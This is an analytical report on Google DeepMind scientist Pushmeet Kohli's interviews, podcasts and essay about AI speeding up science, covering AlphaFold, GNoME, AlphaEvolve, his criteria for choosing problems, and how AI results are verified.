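# Pushmeet Kohli's interviews and podcasts on AI accelerating science

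## Who is Pushmeet Kohli, and where has he spoken about AI and science?

Pushmeet Kohli is a computer scientist who leads the science unit at Google DeepMind, an AI research laboratory. His unit built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and later built systems for materials science, genetics and mathematics. In podcasts, press interviews, lectures and an essay, he has argued that AI is already speeding up science. In Sequoia Capital's July 2025 podcast episode *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, the hosts asked whether discovery was about to take off, and he replied that "we are living through the middle of it".

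### Career and posts

Kohli grew up in Dehradun, India, and moved to Britain to study, according to TIME, which named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023. He holds an engineering degree from NIT Warangal and a doctorate from Oxford Brookes University, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pushmeet Kohli*. He then spent nearly 11 years at Microsoft and rose to director of research in its Cognition group, which wanted to build AI that could do almost any type of task a person can.

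Kohli's early research dealt with computer vision and with software that corrects its own errors. He found the puzzles exciting but felt "a lingering desire to understand the deeper nature of our world", as he wrote in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026). A chance meeting with Demis Hassabis, who had cofounded DeepMind and was its chief executive, led him to join the company in 2017. He soon set up a team on safe and reliable AI, and Hassabis also encouraged him to found and lead a programme in AI for science. Kohli gives no founding date for the programme, but in a conversation published as *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (Lubroth, 2026) he spoke of eight to nine years of projects, which puts the start in 2017 or 2018.

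Kohli told Iannaccone (2025), in *AlphaFold Changed Science. After 5 Years, It's Still Evolving*, that his role is to find scientific problems where AI could make a large difference, work out what progress would require, and bring together a team from several disciplines. He calls the best targets "root node" problems, meaning those whose solution would open up many further lines of research.

Kohli is now a vice president at Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other organisations. Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* gives his DeepMind title as "VP of Research", while Lubroth gives it as "VP of Science and Strategic Initiatives". His unit's remit has expanded well beyond biology, and Google's *Pushmeet Kohli* also lists materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

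The leadership above Kohli changed in August 2026, when Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became the laboratory's chair and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff about these moves but did not mention Kohli or the science unit. Google's profiles of Kohli show no change of post.

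### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

Most of what Kohli says about science starts from AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that carry out most of the functions in a living cell. Each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by binding to a particular site on a protein. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but working out the shape is much harder because a chain could in principle fold in an enormous number of ways.

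Before AlphaFold 2, scientists had to do experiments to get a reliable protein structure. Kohli wrote in his essay that each protein took years of work and hundreds of thousands of dollars, while on Sequoia's podcast he said one to five years and perhaps a million dollars. Laboratories had worked out about 180,000 structures this way, according to Kahn's *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app* (2025). Computer methods were accurate only about half the time, and biochemists could not tell in advance which predictions to trust.

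AlphaFold 2 uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. DeepMind trained it on known protein structures and on genetic sequences, including information about which parts of a sequence tend to change together as proteins evolve. These parts often touch in the folded protein, so they help reveal its shape. DeepMind tested AlphaFold at CASP, a recurring contest to predict protein structures that the organisers have not yet made public. The first version had the best results in 2018, but Kohli writes that it was too inaccurate to be scientifically useful. A team led by John Jumper rebuilt it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached near-atomic accuracy.

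DeepMind then ran the system on nearly every catalogued protein and put the results in a free database, which now holds more than 200 million predictions. TIME reported over 1 million researchers using it in 2023, a16z's *Can AI Advance Science?* (2024) gave 1.7 million, and Kahn reported more than 3.3 million users in November 2025. Kohli likes to tell of a biologist who came up to him after a talk. The man had collected laboratory data on one protein for ten years without finding its structure. AlphaFold 2 then gave him an answer that fitted the data perfectly, and he wanted to know what to do next.

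On Sequoia's podcast, Kohli said that AlphaFold 2 could find the structure of "all proteins on the planet". This is accurate about coverage but overstates the quality of the predictions, which varies. AlphaFold gives each prediction a confidence score, and Kahn put the share of high-confidence predictions at about 36% for human proteins and 73% for the bacterium *E. coli*. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and neither AlphaFold nor laboratory imaging reveals much about them.

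The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Hassabis and Jumper for AlphaFold and to David Baker for computational protein design. Kohli was not a laureate, but he ran the science programme in which the AlphaFold team worked. This distinction is easy to miss because the prize is sometimes attributed to AlphaFold itself. Google Research describes AlphaFold as "Nobel Prize-winning", and Kohli said on Sequoia's podcast that AlphaFold 2 "won the Nobel Prize last year". His essay names the three laureates correctly and credits Jumper with leading the redesign.

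Five later systems come up again and again in his interviews:

- GNoME predicts which of the many possible arrangements of atoms would make stable materials, and it has produced a list of 380,000 promising candidates.
- AlphaProof searches for formal proofs, which are proofs in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step.
- AlphaGenome, which now has a successor in AlphaGenome 2, predicts how small changes in DNA affect the processes that switch genes on and off.
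- AlphaEvolve pairs a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code, with an automatic scoring program, and improves computer programs over many generations.
- AI co-scientist runs several copies of Gemini, Google's LLM, in different roles, so that some propose research hypotheses while others criticise and rank them.

### The appearances and the quality of the record

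Many of Kohli's longer conversations have been with his employer, Google DeepMind, or with investors. Hannah Fry, who presents the podcast that DeepMind commissions, has had him on at least three times. Those episodes include *AI: Supercharging Scientific Exploration with Pushmeet Kohli* and one, listed by Moon.fm, that marked ten years since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Google's *Listen to a discussion on how AI can power scientific breakthroughs* (2025) comes from a second in-house podcast, Release Notes. Kohli has also spoken with the venture capital firms a16z and Sequoia, and the questions sometimes reflect their interests as investors. For example, one of Sequoia's hosts asked him which fields would be "most lucrative" for systems like AlphaEvolve.

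Journalists at TIME, Fortune, WIRED and the BBC had no such stake. The BBC brought in an outside scientist, Clare Bryant of the University of Cambridge, for BBC Inside Science's *How is AI going to change science?* (2026). Lubroth, who writes for the biology newsletter Decoding Bio, asked Kohli some of the hardest questions, including one about a *Nature* paper's finding that AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. Kohli has also spoken on stage. He gave a recorded lecture, *Leveraging AI for Science*, in April 2022, and appeared with Kathleen Fisher, head of the British research funding agency ARIA, in SXSW London's *Reimagining Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI* in June 2026.

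| Date | Appearance | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | DeepMind podcast | DeepMind's science programme | Recording |
| April 2022 | Lecture, Kohli | Machine learning for large scientific datasets | Recording, abstract |
| May 2024 | a16z podcast | Whether AI can make new discoveries | Recording |
| October 2024 | DeepMind podcast, Fry | AlphaFold, materials, weather, mathematics | Recording |
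| July 2025 | Sequoia Capital podcast | AlphaEvolve, AI co-scientist | Full transcript |
| September 2025 | Release Notes, Google | Choice of problems, AI co-scientist | Recording |
| November 2025 | Fortune, Kahn | Five years of AlphaFold 2 | Short quotations |
| December 2025 | WIRED, Iannaccone | AlphaFold, AI co-scientist, simulating cells | Interview translated from Italian |
| Winter/Spring 2026 | *Daedalus* essay, Kohli | AI across the sciences | His own text |
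| March 2026 | DeepMind podcast, listed by Moon.fm | Legacy of AlphaGo | Recording |
| May 2026 | Decoding Bio, Lubroth | Choice of problems, forms of intelligence | Edited transcript |
| June 2026 | SXSW London | What breakthrough research needs | Programme entry |
| June 2026 | BBC Inside Science | AI co-scientist in the laboratory | Recording |

The essay is the safest guide to his considered views, since he wrote it for publication. Sequoia's transcript is the fullest record of him speaking, and it keeps his hesitations, but it contains errors. It has a mathematician discovering unrecognised "cemeteries" in a problem, where Kohli surely said "symmetries". He also dates the release of AlphaFold 2 to the end of 2021, a year after its debut. The line that the "harness" architecture "is everything" comes from a summary above the transcript, which Sequoia wrote for company founders. Kohli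 uses the word "harness" for the scoring and search procedure around a model, but he never makes so strong a claim about it.

Lubroth edited his transcript for readability. The WIRED interview first appeared in the magazine's Italian edition, so if Kohli answered in English, his words were translated into Italian and back. That makes the interview weaker evidence of his phrasing than of his opinions, for which it is still good evidence. For several of the other recordings, the readily available text is a short description by the host, which can be blunter than Kohli is. The BBC, for instance, attributes to him the view that science is moving away from being "a strictly human endeavour". In his essay, Kohli writes that AI is beginning to do science, but also that it will not replace scientists.

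Far more of his own words are therefore available from July 2025 onwards than from before then. For the earlier years, this report uses the subjects of the talks and episodes as a guide to what he said in them.

### From specialised models to general agents

The subjects Kohli spoke about changed between 2022 and 2025. In the abstract of his 2022 lecture, he started with how particle colliders and genome projects produce more data than any one person can take in, and said machine learning can help make sense of it. The further reading for the October 2024 podcast covers systems for materials, weather and geometry, each made for that field alone. By July 2025 he was talking mostly about AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist. These are agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often using tools or other models.

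Kohli told Sequoia's hosts how his team moved from specialized to more general systems. The first, AlphaTensor, was an agent that only looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in much of computing. FunSearch came next and used an LLM. It could work on different problems, but a mathematician first had to write a template for the algorithm, and the model filled in one small function. AlphaEvolve needs no template. It searches over whole programs, in languages that include Python, C++ and the chip-design language Verilog, and requires only a quick and trustworthy way to score each attempt. AI co-scientist is more flexible still, because a researcher can describe a problem to it in words.

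In mathematics, too, a general model overtook a specialised one. In 2024 AlphaProof, together with a geometry system, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and reached the silver-medal standard. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five and reached gold. Kohli notes in his essay that this version incorporated some findings from AlphaProof.

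In May 2026 he described to Lubroth a scheme that covers both kinds of system. He said AI has at least three forms of intelligence, though people tend to think of intelligence as one thing. Common intelligence covers what many people can do, such as transcribing speech or copying numbers out of a table. It is useful to science because of its scale, he said, as an agent can gather from the literature in hours what used to take one or more doctoral students two years. He cited no study for that comparison. Expert intelligence is the ability to make a diagnosis or solve an Olympiad problem, and it would let mathematicians prove and formalise theorems in bulk. Superhuman intelligence deals with problems that no human can solve, and his example is AlphaFold.

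The scheme ranks tasks by how many people could do them, not by how the AI works, so its levels don't match the division between specialised models and agents. AlphaProof is specialised, but its Olympiad results are expert work. AlphaEvolve is general and falls between two levels. According to Kohli's essay, it matched the best known solution in 75% of cases and beat it in 20% on a set of more than fifty open mathematical problems. The superhuman label needs qualifying for AlphaFold, because people had found some 180,000 protein structures by experiment, though nobody could determine a protein's shape from its sequence.

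Kohli does not expect agents to make the specialised models obsolete. He told Lubroth that AI has two roles, with some systems solving problems that nobody else can and others speeding up research in general. The two kinds of system are also starting to work together. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) explains that an agent can use specialised models for proteins, materials or weather as tools during a longer investigation.

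## Which scientific problems does he think suit AI?

Kohli chooses problems by asking what experts in a field expect, then looking for cases where he thinks they are wrong about the timing. He gave Lubroth the fullest account of this method, as four conditions:

1. Experts agree that a solution would transform the field.
2. They agree that somebody will solve the problem eventually.
3. Almost all of them think it will take more than five to ten years.
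4. Kohli's team thinks the experts are right about the importance and the inevitability but wrong about the wait, and that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of the time.

These conditions rule out problems that are small, hopeless, or about to be solved by another group. The last condition is a bet that the team can solve a problem sooner than the field expects, for example in three to five years when experts expect it to take ten.

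Kohli uses the phrase "root node" slightly differently from one source to the next. He told Iannaccone that root nodes are problems where scientists agree a solution would be transformative but conventional approaches won't deliver one in the next five to ten years. He compared knowledge to a tree, with each solved root problem opening new branches of research. In his essay, Kohli defines root nodes only by their importance, and asks separately which of them will resist traditional methods for the next decade. Neither definition requires experts to think a solution is inevitable, or the team to think it can find one sooner than experts expect, so an important problem with no prospect of a solution could qualify.

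The unit has started only about two projects a year over eight or nine years. Kohli told Lubroth that the slow part is defining the problem. Before a project starts, the team has to understand why the problem matters and which measurements would show progress. He said this work "cannot be short-circuited". The team then recruits specialists who know what others have tried, and works out how to combine those techniques with machine learning and what data that would take.

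He expects people to keep choosing the problems. An AI system would need a model of society as a whole to identify the problem humanity should care about most, he said, and no system has one.

Kohli doesn't think any type of problem is permanently beyond AI. Lubroth asked him whether AI can only answer questions within existing theories, or could also invent new concepts, as Einstein did with relativity. Kohli rejected the distinction because he sees a concept as a short name for a series of operations that recurs in solutions, so a system that finds new solutions has already done much of the work of inventing a concept. He admitted that turning AlphaEvolve's algorithms into concepts people can use would take more research on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their answers. When asked for a scientific problem that nobody could ever solve, he said he would need to see a proof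 that it was unsolvable, such as a mathematical lower bound on the number of steps any algorithm must take, and he knew of no such proof for a specific problem in science. His "inevitable" condition therefore depends on what experts believe, and they can be wrong about whether a solution is inevitable as well as when it will come.

### Protein folding as the model case

The four conditions are little help in judging whether AI is the right tool. For that, Kohli's essay lists three technical ingredients: a vast number of possible answers to search, a clear and measurable goal, and plenty of data to learn from. He finds all three in protein folding.

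The search space was too large for any computer to try every option, since there are more possible protein structures than atoms in the universe, according to Kahn. DeepMind had faced the same difficulty in Go, where AlphaGo combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. Scientists also had reason to think the problem had an answer. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein's genetic sequence fully determines its shape, which would mean that the sequence contains all the information a model needs.

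The data came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive where biologists had deposited structures for decades. The measure was CASP, the contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020. Its organisers compare each team's predictions with unreleased laboratory structures, so a model can't succeed by memorising known ones.

The first AlphaFold beat every rival at CASP in 2018, but CASP measures accuracy as well as rank, so DeepMind could tell that it wasn't yet good enough. In Scientific American's August 2026 article *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, CASP cofounder John Moult said DeepMind had chosen a problem where it could test its success "in a clean way" and "genuinely show themselves".

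CASP's benchmark made protein folding a good problem for AI. Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, but the phrase applies to that benchmark, not to structural biology as a whole. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict these shapes or how other molecules will bind to the proteins.

Protein folding fits Kohli's four criteria almost perfectly, but it isn't an independent test of them, because he set them out years after AlphaFold had succeeded and uses AlphaFold as his main example.

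A problem with few existing examples can still suit AI if a computer can check each answer, because the system can then generate its own training data. Mathematicians had written few formal proofs for AlphaProof to learn from, so Kohli's team trained a version of Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. AlphaProof then practised on millions of problems and learned from every proof that Lean verified.

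### GNoME and the choice of measure

GNoME, the system that looks for new materials, also had all three ingredients. Chemistry allows billions of arrangements of atoms. For training data, the team had about 20,000 stable materials found by experiment and another 28,000 found by conventional computation. The goal was to find stable materials, which don't tend to break down into compounds with lower energy. Physicists know the quantum laws that determine stability, but calculating with them is slow. GNoME learned a fast approximation and used it to scan millions of candidates.

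Kohli writes that the system proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable enough to have possible uses. He says the results include 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene and more than 500 lithium-ion conductors that might improve batteries, 25 times as many as researchers had previously reported. His team released the stable candidates and estimated that they represented "eight hundred years' worth of scientific progress".

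Kohli's essay does not show how the team reached that figure. Dividing 380,000 by 800 gives 475 materials a year, so the estimate may simply compare the length of GNoME's list with the rate at which scientists had been finding stable materials. If so, it counts a predicted material the same as one that somebody has made and measured. It also measures progress in materials science by the number of stable compounds on a list.

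Stability is a weak guide to usefulness. A battery designer also needs to know how well a material conducts, what it costs, and whether a factory can make it. Stability isn't strictly necessary either, since diamond lasts even though it is slightly less stable than graphite at everyday pressure. AlphaFold's target was much closer to what its users wanted. Biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins that already exist, and CASP checked the predictions against laboratory measurements. Nobody has ever made most of GNoME's candidate materials, and a prediction of stability doesn't include a method for making them.

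Kohli accepts much of this. He writes that laboratories must still make and test the most promising candidates, and that scientists have "further to go" before they can design materials to order on a computer. He compares GNoME with his team's early work on protein folding, which also fell short of being useful. This is a more modest claim than the one about eight centuries of progress, and it fits the evidence better. He describes a shortage of useful new materials as the bottleneck in materials science, and GNoME has supplied a long list of candidates to search.

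### The virtual cell and missing data

Kohli's main example of a problem that lacks data is the virtual cell, a computer model that would predict how a living cell behaves. He told Iannaccone that reliable simulations would let researchers test drug candidates before making them and work out how diseases start. Building a virtual cell is one of his main ambitions for the coming years.

He told Lubroth that there are two ways to give a model the data it needs. One is to simulate the cell from its parts and train the model on the results. He doubts that this will work soon, because even supercomputers built to simulate the motion of molecules over milliseconds were not enough for protein folding, and a cell is far more complicated. The other is to measure real cells. He said that a protein gives roughly the same result in a laboratory in Asia, Europe or Africa, but cells can behave quite differently.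 Collections of cell data such as CELLxGENE contain so much variation and noise that it is hard to train models on them.

Kohli wants biologists to find out how much data they need by working out scaling laws. In LLM research, these are formulas for how a model's errors fall as it gets larger and is trained with more data and computing power. The pattern is regular enough that researchers can use small experiments to estimate how well a much larger model will do. Kohli said scaling laws for cells would have to cover the variety of data as well as the quantity, including different cell types and interventions, such as adding a drug or switching off a gene.

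Such laws would let funders estimate what a dataset would achieve before paying for it. But scaling laws for LLMs depend on an agreed measure of error, usually how well a model predicts the next word. Biologists have no single equivalent for a cell. Besides gathering more data, they would need to decide what a virtual cell should predict, and then set up something like CASP to test it.

Kohli is pursuing it anyway. He told Iannaccone that his team wants to understand the nucleus first, including when the cell reads each part of its genetic code, and then work outwards. He expected this to take "several more years". His team will evidently work on a problem even while some of his ingredients are still missing.

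### Projects that stalled or ended

Successes alone can't show how well the four conditions work, because a team with enough talent and computing power would have some successes even with a poor method. The failures would be more informative, but Kohli says little about them. He told Kahn that AlphaFold could have failed in "many, many ways". In that article, his essay, and his interviews with Lubroth and Iannaccone, he doesn't name any project that his unit dropped.

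The closest Kohli comes to naming a poorly chosen problem is cell genomics. He told Lubroth that his team found it needed much more data in this field and that the existing collections weren't good enough. He concluded that the work needs more time and investment, not that anyone should give it up. He may be right, but if every setback is put down to a lack of data, no setback can show that a team chose the wrong problem. A fair test would need the outcomes of all sixteen to eighteen projects, how long each took, and how long outside experts had expected it to take.

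Scientific American reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the team behind AlphaFold, its most famous project, and that many members had moved to other work more than a year earlier. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same, asking, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

The four conditions may now describe the unit's past work better than its future work. In July 2026, about three months after the Lubroth interview came out, Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on grand challenges, each project with a concrete goal, but that "the strategy has evolved". The Decoder's report on his remarks described the old approach as abandoned, though Kohli's own words don't go that far. The report also said that the laboratory is *also* building general systems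 on top of Gemini to assist scientists, which need not mean an end to dedicated projects. Still, a general assistant doesn't need a team to spend months defining one problem for it, and the scientists who use it can choose problems that don't meet Kohli's conditions.

### Does AI narrow science?

If scientists choose their own problems, they may crowd into fields where AI already works well. Lubroth asked Kohli about a *Nature* paper on this. By Lubroth's account, it found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, receive five times as many citations and become project leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't. But it also found that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 5% and reduces their engagement with one another by 22%, as work moves towards the areas with the most data.

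Kohli called this "a classic correlation versus causation phenomenon". He said fields with plenty of data, where scientists already use computers heavily, will take up AI first. He said others will follow as they gather data and find ways to measure progress, and that all fields will benefit in the long run.

His objection is reasonable for the figures on careers, because scientists who take up AI early may be more ambitious or better funded than their colleagues, and might have published more without it. It is less convincing for the range of topics. Kohli himself says that AI arrives first where data is plentiful. If it also makes work in those areas faster and more rewarding, it gives scientists a reason to move there, and so would be a cause of the narrowing rather than just correlated with it.

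Whether the narrowing passes depends on who pays to collect data in the neglected fields. Kohli's criteria give his own unit little reason to start there. His technical ingredients favour fields with large archives and agreed tests, and his first condition favours problems that experts already consider important, so a question that only a few people are asking would fail it. He also told Lubroth that fields will have to become more quantitative to benefit, which may be hard for those whose subject matter is difficult to count.

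Some evidence also suggests that AI can broaden science. Moult said that AlphaFold "opened up large areas of science", and Kahn describes how researchers used it to help find a previously unknown group of proteins that sperm need to fertilise an egg. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, told Kahn he was most pleased by discoveries where scientists "didn't even know what to look for". A tool from a field rich in data can lead to new questions in other fields. But these individual cases can't show that science as a whole is getting broader.

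### His forecasts so far

In his early 2026 essay, Kohli wrote that predicting more than a few months ahead "feels like a fool's errand", but he predicted that AI would take on the Millennium Prize Problems and the design of high-temperature superconductors. He wrote that it might also simulate entire cells. Within five years, he expected AI to have enabled "dozens, if not more" breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize.

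Kohli wrote that AI had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, but that it was "only a matter of time". His essay mentioned his team's work with mathematicians towards one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The question is whether these equations can break down even when the forces acting on the fluid are mathematically smooth, as Quanta Magazine explains. Months after Kohli's forecast, in September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that they can, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

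The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It states that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at complex numbers with real part ½, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions. If it is true, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by more than about √*x* log *x*.

The proof came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the model Claude. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

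Alpöge guided the search, starting it in an easier area of mathematics and then steering it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Progress was also very fast. As recently as August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased version of Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but improved a known bound on the share of zeros that obey it.

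Kohli was right that AI would solve these problems, but the systems that solved them belonged to Google's rivals. The results support his view of what suits AI, because mathematics has an enormous space of possible arguments and Lean can check exactly whether a proof is correct.

His other forecasts are harder to judge. He gave no date for superconductors, and his essay doesn't list any among GNoME's results. Designing one requires predicting how a material conducts electricity, which is a different task from predicting whether it is stable. The simulated cell looks further off, since he told Lubroth in May 2026 that "we are very far from simulating a whole cell".

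Kohli's forecast of dozens of Nobel-level breakthroughs runs until early 2031. The Nobel committees award three science prizes a year, in physics, chemistry and medicine, or fifteen in five years. Even two dozen breakthroughs would outnumber the prizes, so the awards can't settle whether he was right. They also tend to come late, and the prize for AlphaFold 2 took four years. Kohli doesn't say who should judge what counts as Nobel-level, or how much of the work AI must do to have "enabled" it.

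## How does he think AI's scientific results should be checked?

For Kohli, how to check a result depends on what tests the field already has. If a program can score answers exactly, he is happy for a model to generate answers freely, because the program will reject the bad ones. Otherwise, he relies on confidence scores and, in the end, on experiments.

### The harness

AlphaEvolve is his clearest example of a harness. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the user writes an evaluator, usually a Python function that tests a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The user also supplies a starting program, which can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

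1. It takes a program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score.

A fast version of Gemini supplies many ideas, and a stronger version occasionally adds better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the top scorers, because a search that follows only the best program so far can get stuck. New programs go through easy tests first, so that little computing time is wasted on hopeless ones.

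LLMs are prone to hallucinations, which are plausible statements or code that turn out to be wrong. Kohli told Sequoia's hosts that these were useful in FunSearch because "some of those hallucinations were, in fact, brilliant new insights". Rejecting a wrong idea takes only computing time, while a right one may be something nobody had thought of. This argument holds only if the evaluator that checks the ideas needs little compute and rarely accepts wrong ones.

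FunSearch used the same loop on a smaller scale. It evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of Python, needed millions of LLM samples, and required an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can test a single program for hours on many machines. It also improves with better LLMs, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from larger ones.

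Both systems produce programs that people can also check by reading them. Kohli said engineers prefer code to a neural network for assigning jobs to Google's computers, because they can debug code when something breaks. When the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg read FunSearch's program for the cap set problem (finding the most points a grid can hold with no three in a line), he noticed symmetries in the problem that nobody had recognised.

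AlphaProof's check is stricter than AlphaEvolve's because Lean accepts or rejects every step of an argument, while AlphaEvolve's evaluator measures how good a finished answer is. AlphaProof proposes possible answers to a problem, then tries to prove or disprove each one by searching through steps that Lean allows. During the 2024 Olympiad, it also generated variations of the contest problems and trained on its proofs of them until it could solve the originals. Kohli contrasts AlphaProof with models that reason in ordinary language, which have far more text to learn from but can produce convincing proofs that contain a false step.

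Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. If somebody translates a problem into Lean wrongly, a flawless proof will answer the wrong question.

### Multiplying two 4×4 matrices

Kohli likes mathematics as a test because its results are precise. His example on Sequoia's podcast was multiplying two 4×4 matrices. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the school method takes 64 multiplications.

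In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He multiplied sums of entries and then combined the results. Two of his seven products are:

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Adding these cancels the a₁₁b₂₂ terms and leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. Similar combinations give the other three entries. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so Strassen's method can be applied twice. It takes seven block multiplications, each requiring seven ordinary ones, for a total of 49.

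AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications by evolving a standard optimisation program into one better at finding such schemes. One of its changes, labelled "hallucination loss" in the code, replaces numbers at random to encourage exploration.

A short program can confirm the result. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which challenges people to find a scheme with 47 multiplications, writes a scheme of *r* multiplications as:

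AB = Σ Lₛ(A) Rₛ(B) Pₛ, for *s* = 1 to *r*

Lₛ(A) and Rₛ(B) are weighted sums of the entries of A and B, respectively. Multiplying them is the only multiplication counted. Pₛ is a 4×4 grid of numbers showing how much of that product to add to each entry of the answer.

The checking program expands the right-hand side and counts how often each product of an entry of A and an entry of B appears in each entry of the answer. That gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers. The 64 that correspond to products in the school method must equal 1, and all the others must equal 0. If they do, the scheme works for every pair of matrices, so the program doesn't need to test examples.

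The arithmetic must be exact, because rounding errors could make a scheme that is only nearly right look correct. AlphaEvolve's evaluator therefore rounds every number in a scheme to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, and Epoch AI rejects entries written as decimals.

Kohli said there was "no sort of arguing" about the improvement from 49 to 48. The lower count is not in dispute, but whether it is a record depends on the kind of numbers in the matrices.

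| Scheme | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | All ordinary numbers, and arithmetic modulo 2 |
| Strassen's method, applied twice | 49 | The same |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Only where 1 + 1 = 0, as in arithmetic modulo 2 |
| AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues | 48 | Complex numbers, and real numbers if the computer uses complex arithmetic |
| Rational version | 48 | Anywhere that division by 2 is possible |

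Mathematicians outside Google produced the rational version. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (June 2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used a symmetry of matrix multiplication to turn AlphaEvolve's scheme into an equivalent one without complex numbers. So by the time Sequoia released its podcast in July 2025, Kohli's unqualified claim was right for ordinary numbers, but wrong for arithmetic modulo 2, where his own team's AlphaTensor had already reached 47 multiplications. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) describes a family of 48-multiplication schemes that work in every field (a number system with division) except those where 1 + 1 = 0.

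It is less clear whether AlphaEvolve was first. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) notes that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result, using complex numbers, in November 2024. Novikov and colleagues also acknowledge older methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, though these can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices as Strassen's can. An evaluator can confirm that a scheme is correct, but someone has to search the literature to find out whether it is new.

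The practical gain is small. When applied recursively five times to 1,024×1,024 matrices, the new scheme uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. But it requires many more additions. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counted 1,264 before any optimisation.

For very large matrices, theorists care about the exponent, which describes how fast the work grows with the size *n* of the matrices. The work grows as about *n*^2.807 with Strassen's method and about *n*^2.792 with the new scheme, but by 2024 other methods had reached *n*^2.371. OpenAI has since lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains that result. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims,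 and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof, which has so far been only partly checked by machine. Kohli had told Lubroth that a proof ruling out an *n*² method, for example, would convince him that a problem is unsolvable.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

No program can confirm a predicted protein shape the way Lean confirms a proof, so biologists need to know which predictions to believe. AlphaFold 2 gives the predicted position of each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and one below 50 means the position is probably unreliable. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurately it has positioned parts of the protein relative to each other, since two well-predicted halves can still be at the wrong angle to each other.

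Kohli argues that these scores matter as much as accuracy. He said on Sequoia's podcast that even if AlphaFold were right 99% of the time, an unlucky scientist might spend a year or two chasing a wrong prediction and then tell others not to use AlphaFold. He thinks scientists trust it because it also indicates when its predictions are likely to be wrong.

He guessed that its real accuracy was "probably at the 90 or 95 percent mark", but he didn't say what he was counting. He seems to have meant the share of confident predictions that are right. He can't have meant the share of human proteins with a high-confidence prediction, because Kahn put that at only 36%.

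*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger et al., 2024) independently compared AlphaFold's predictions with data from X-ray crystallography. About a tenth of the parts in which AlphaFold had the highest confidence contained substantial errors. That is close to Kohli's guess, but it weakens his argument about trust, because the confidence scores did not flag these errors. A chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket in a protein would still want an experimental structure.

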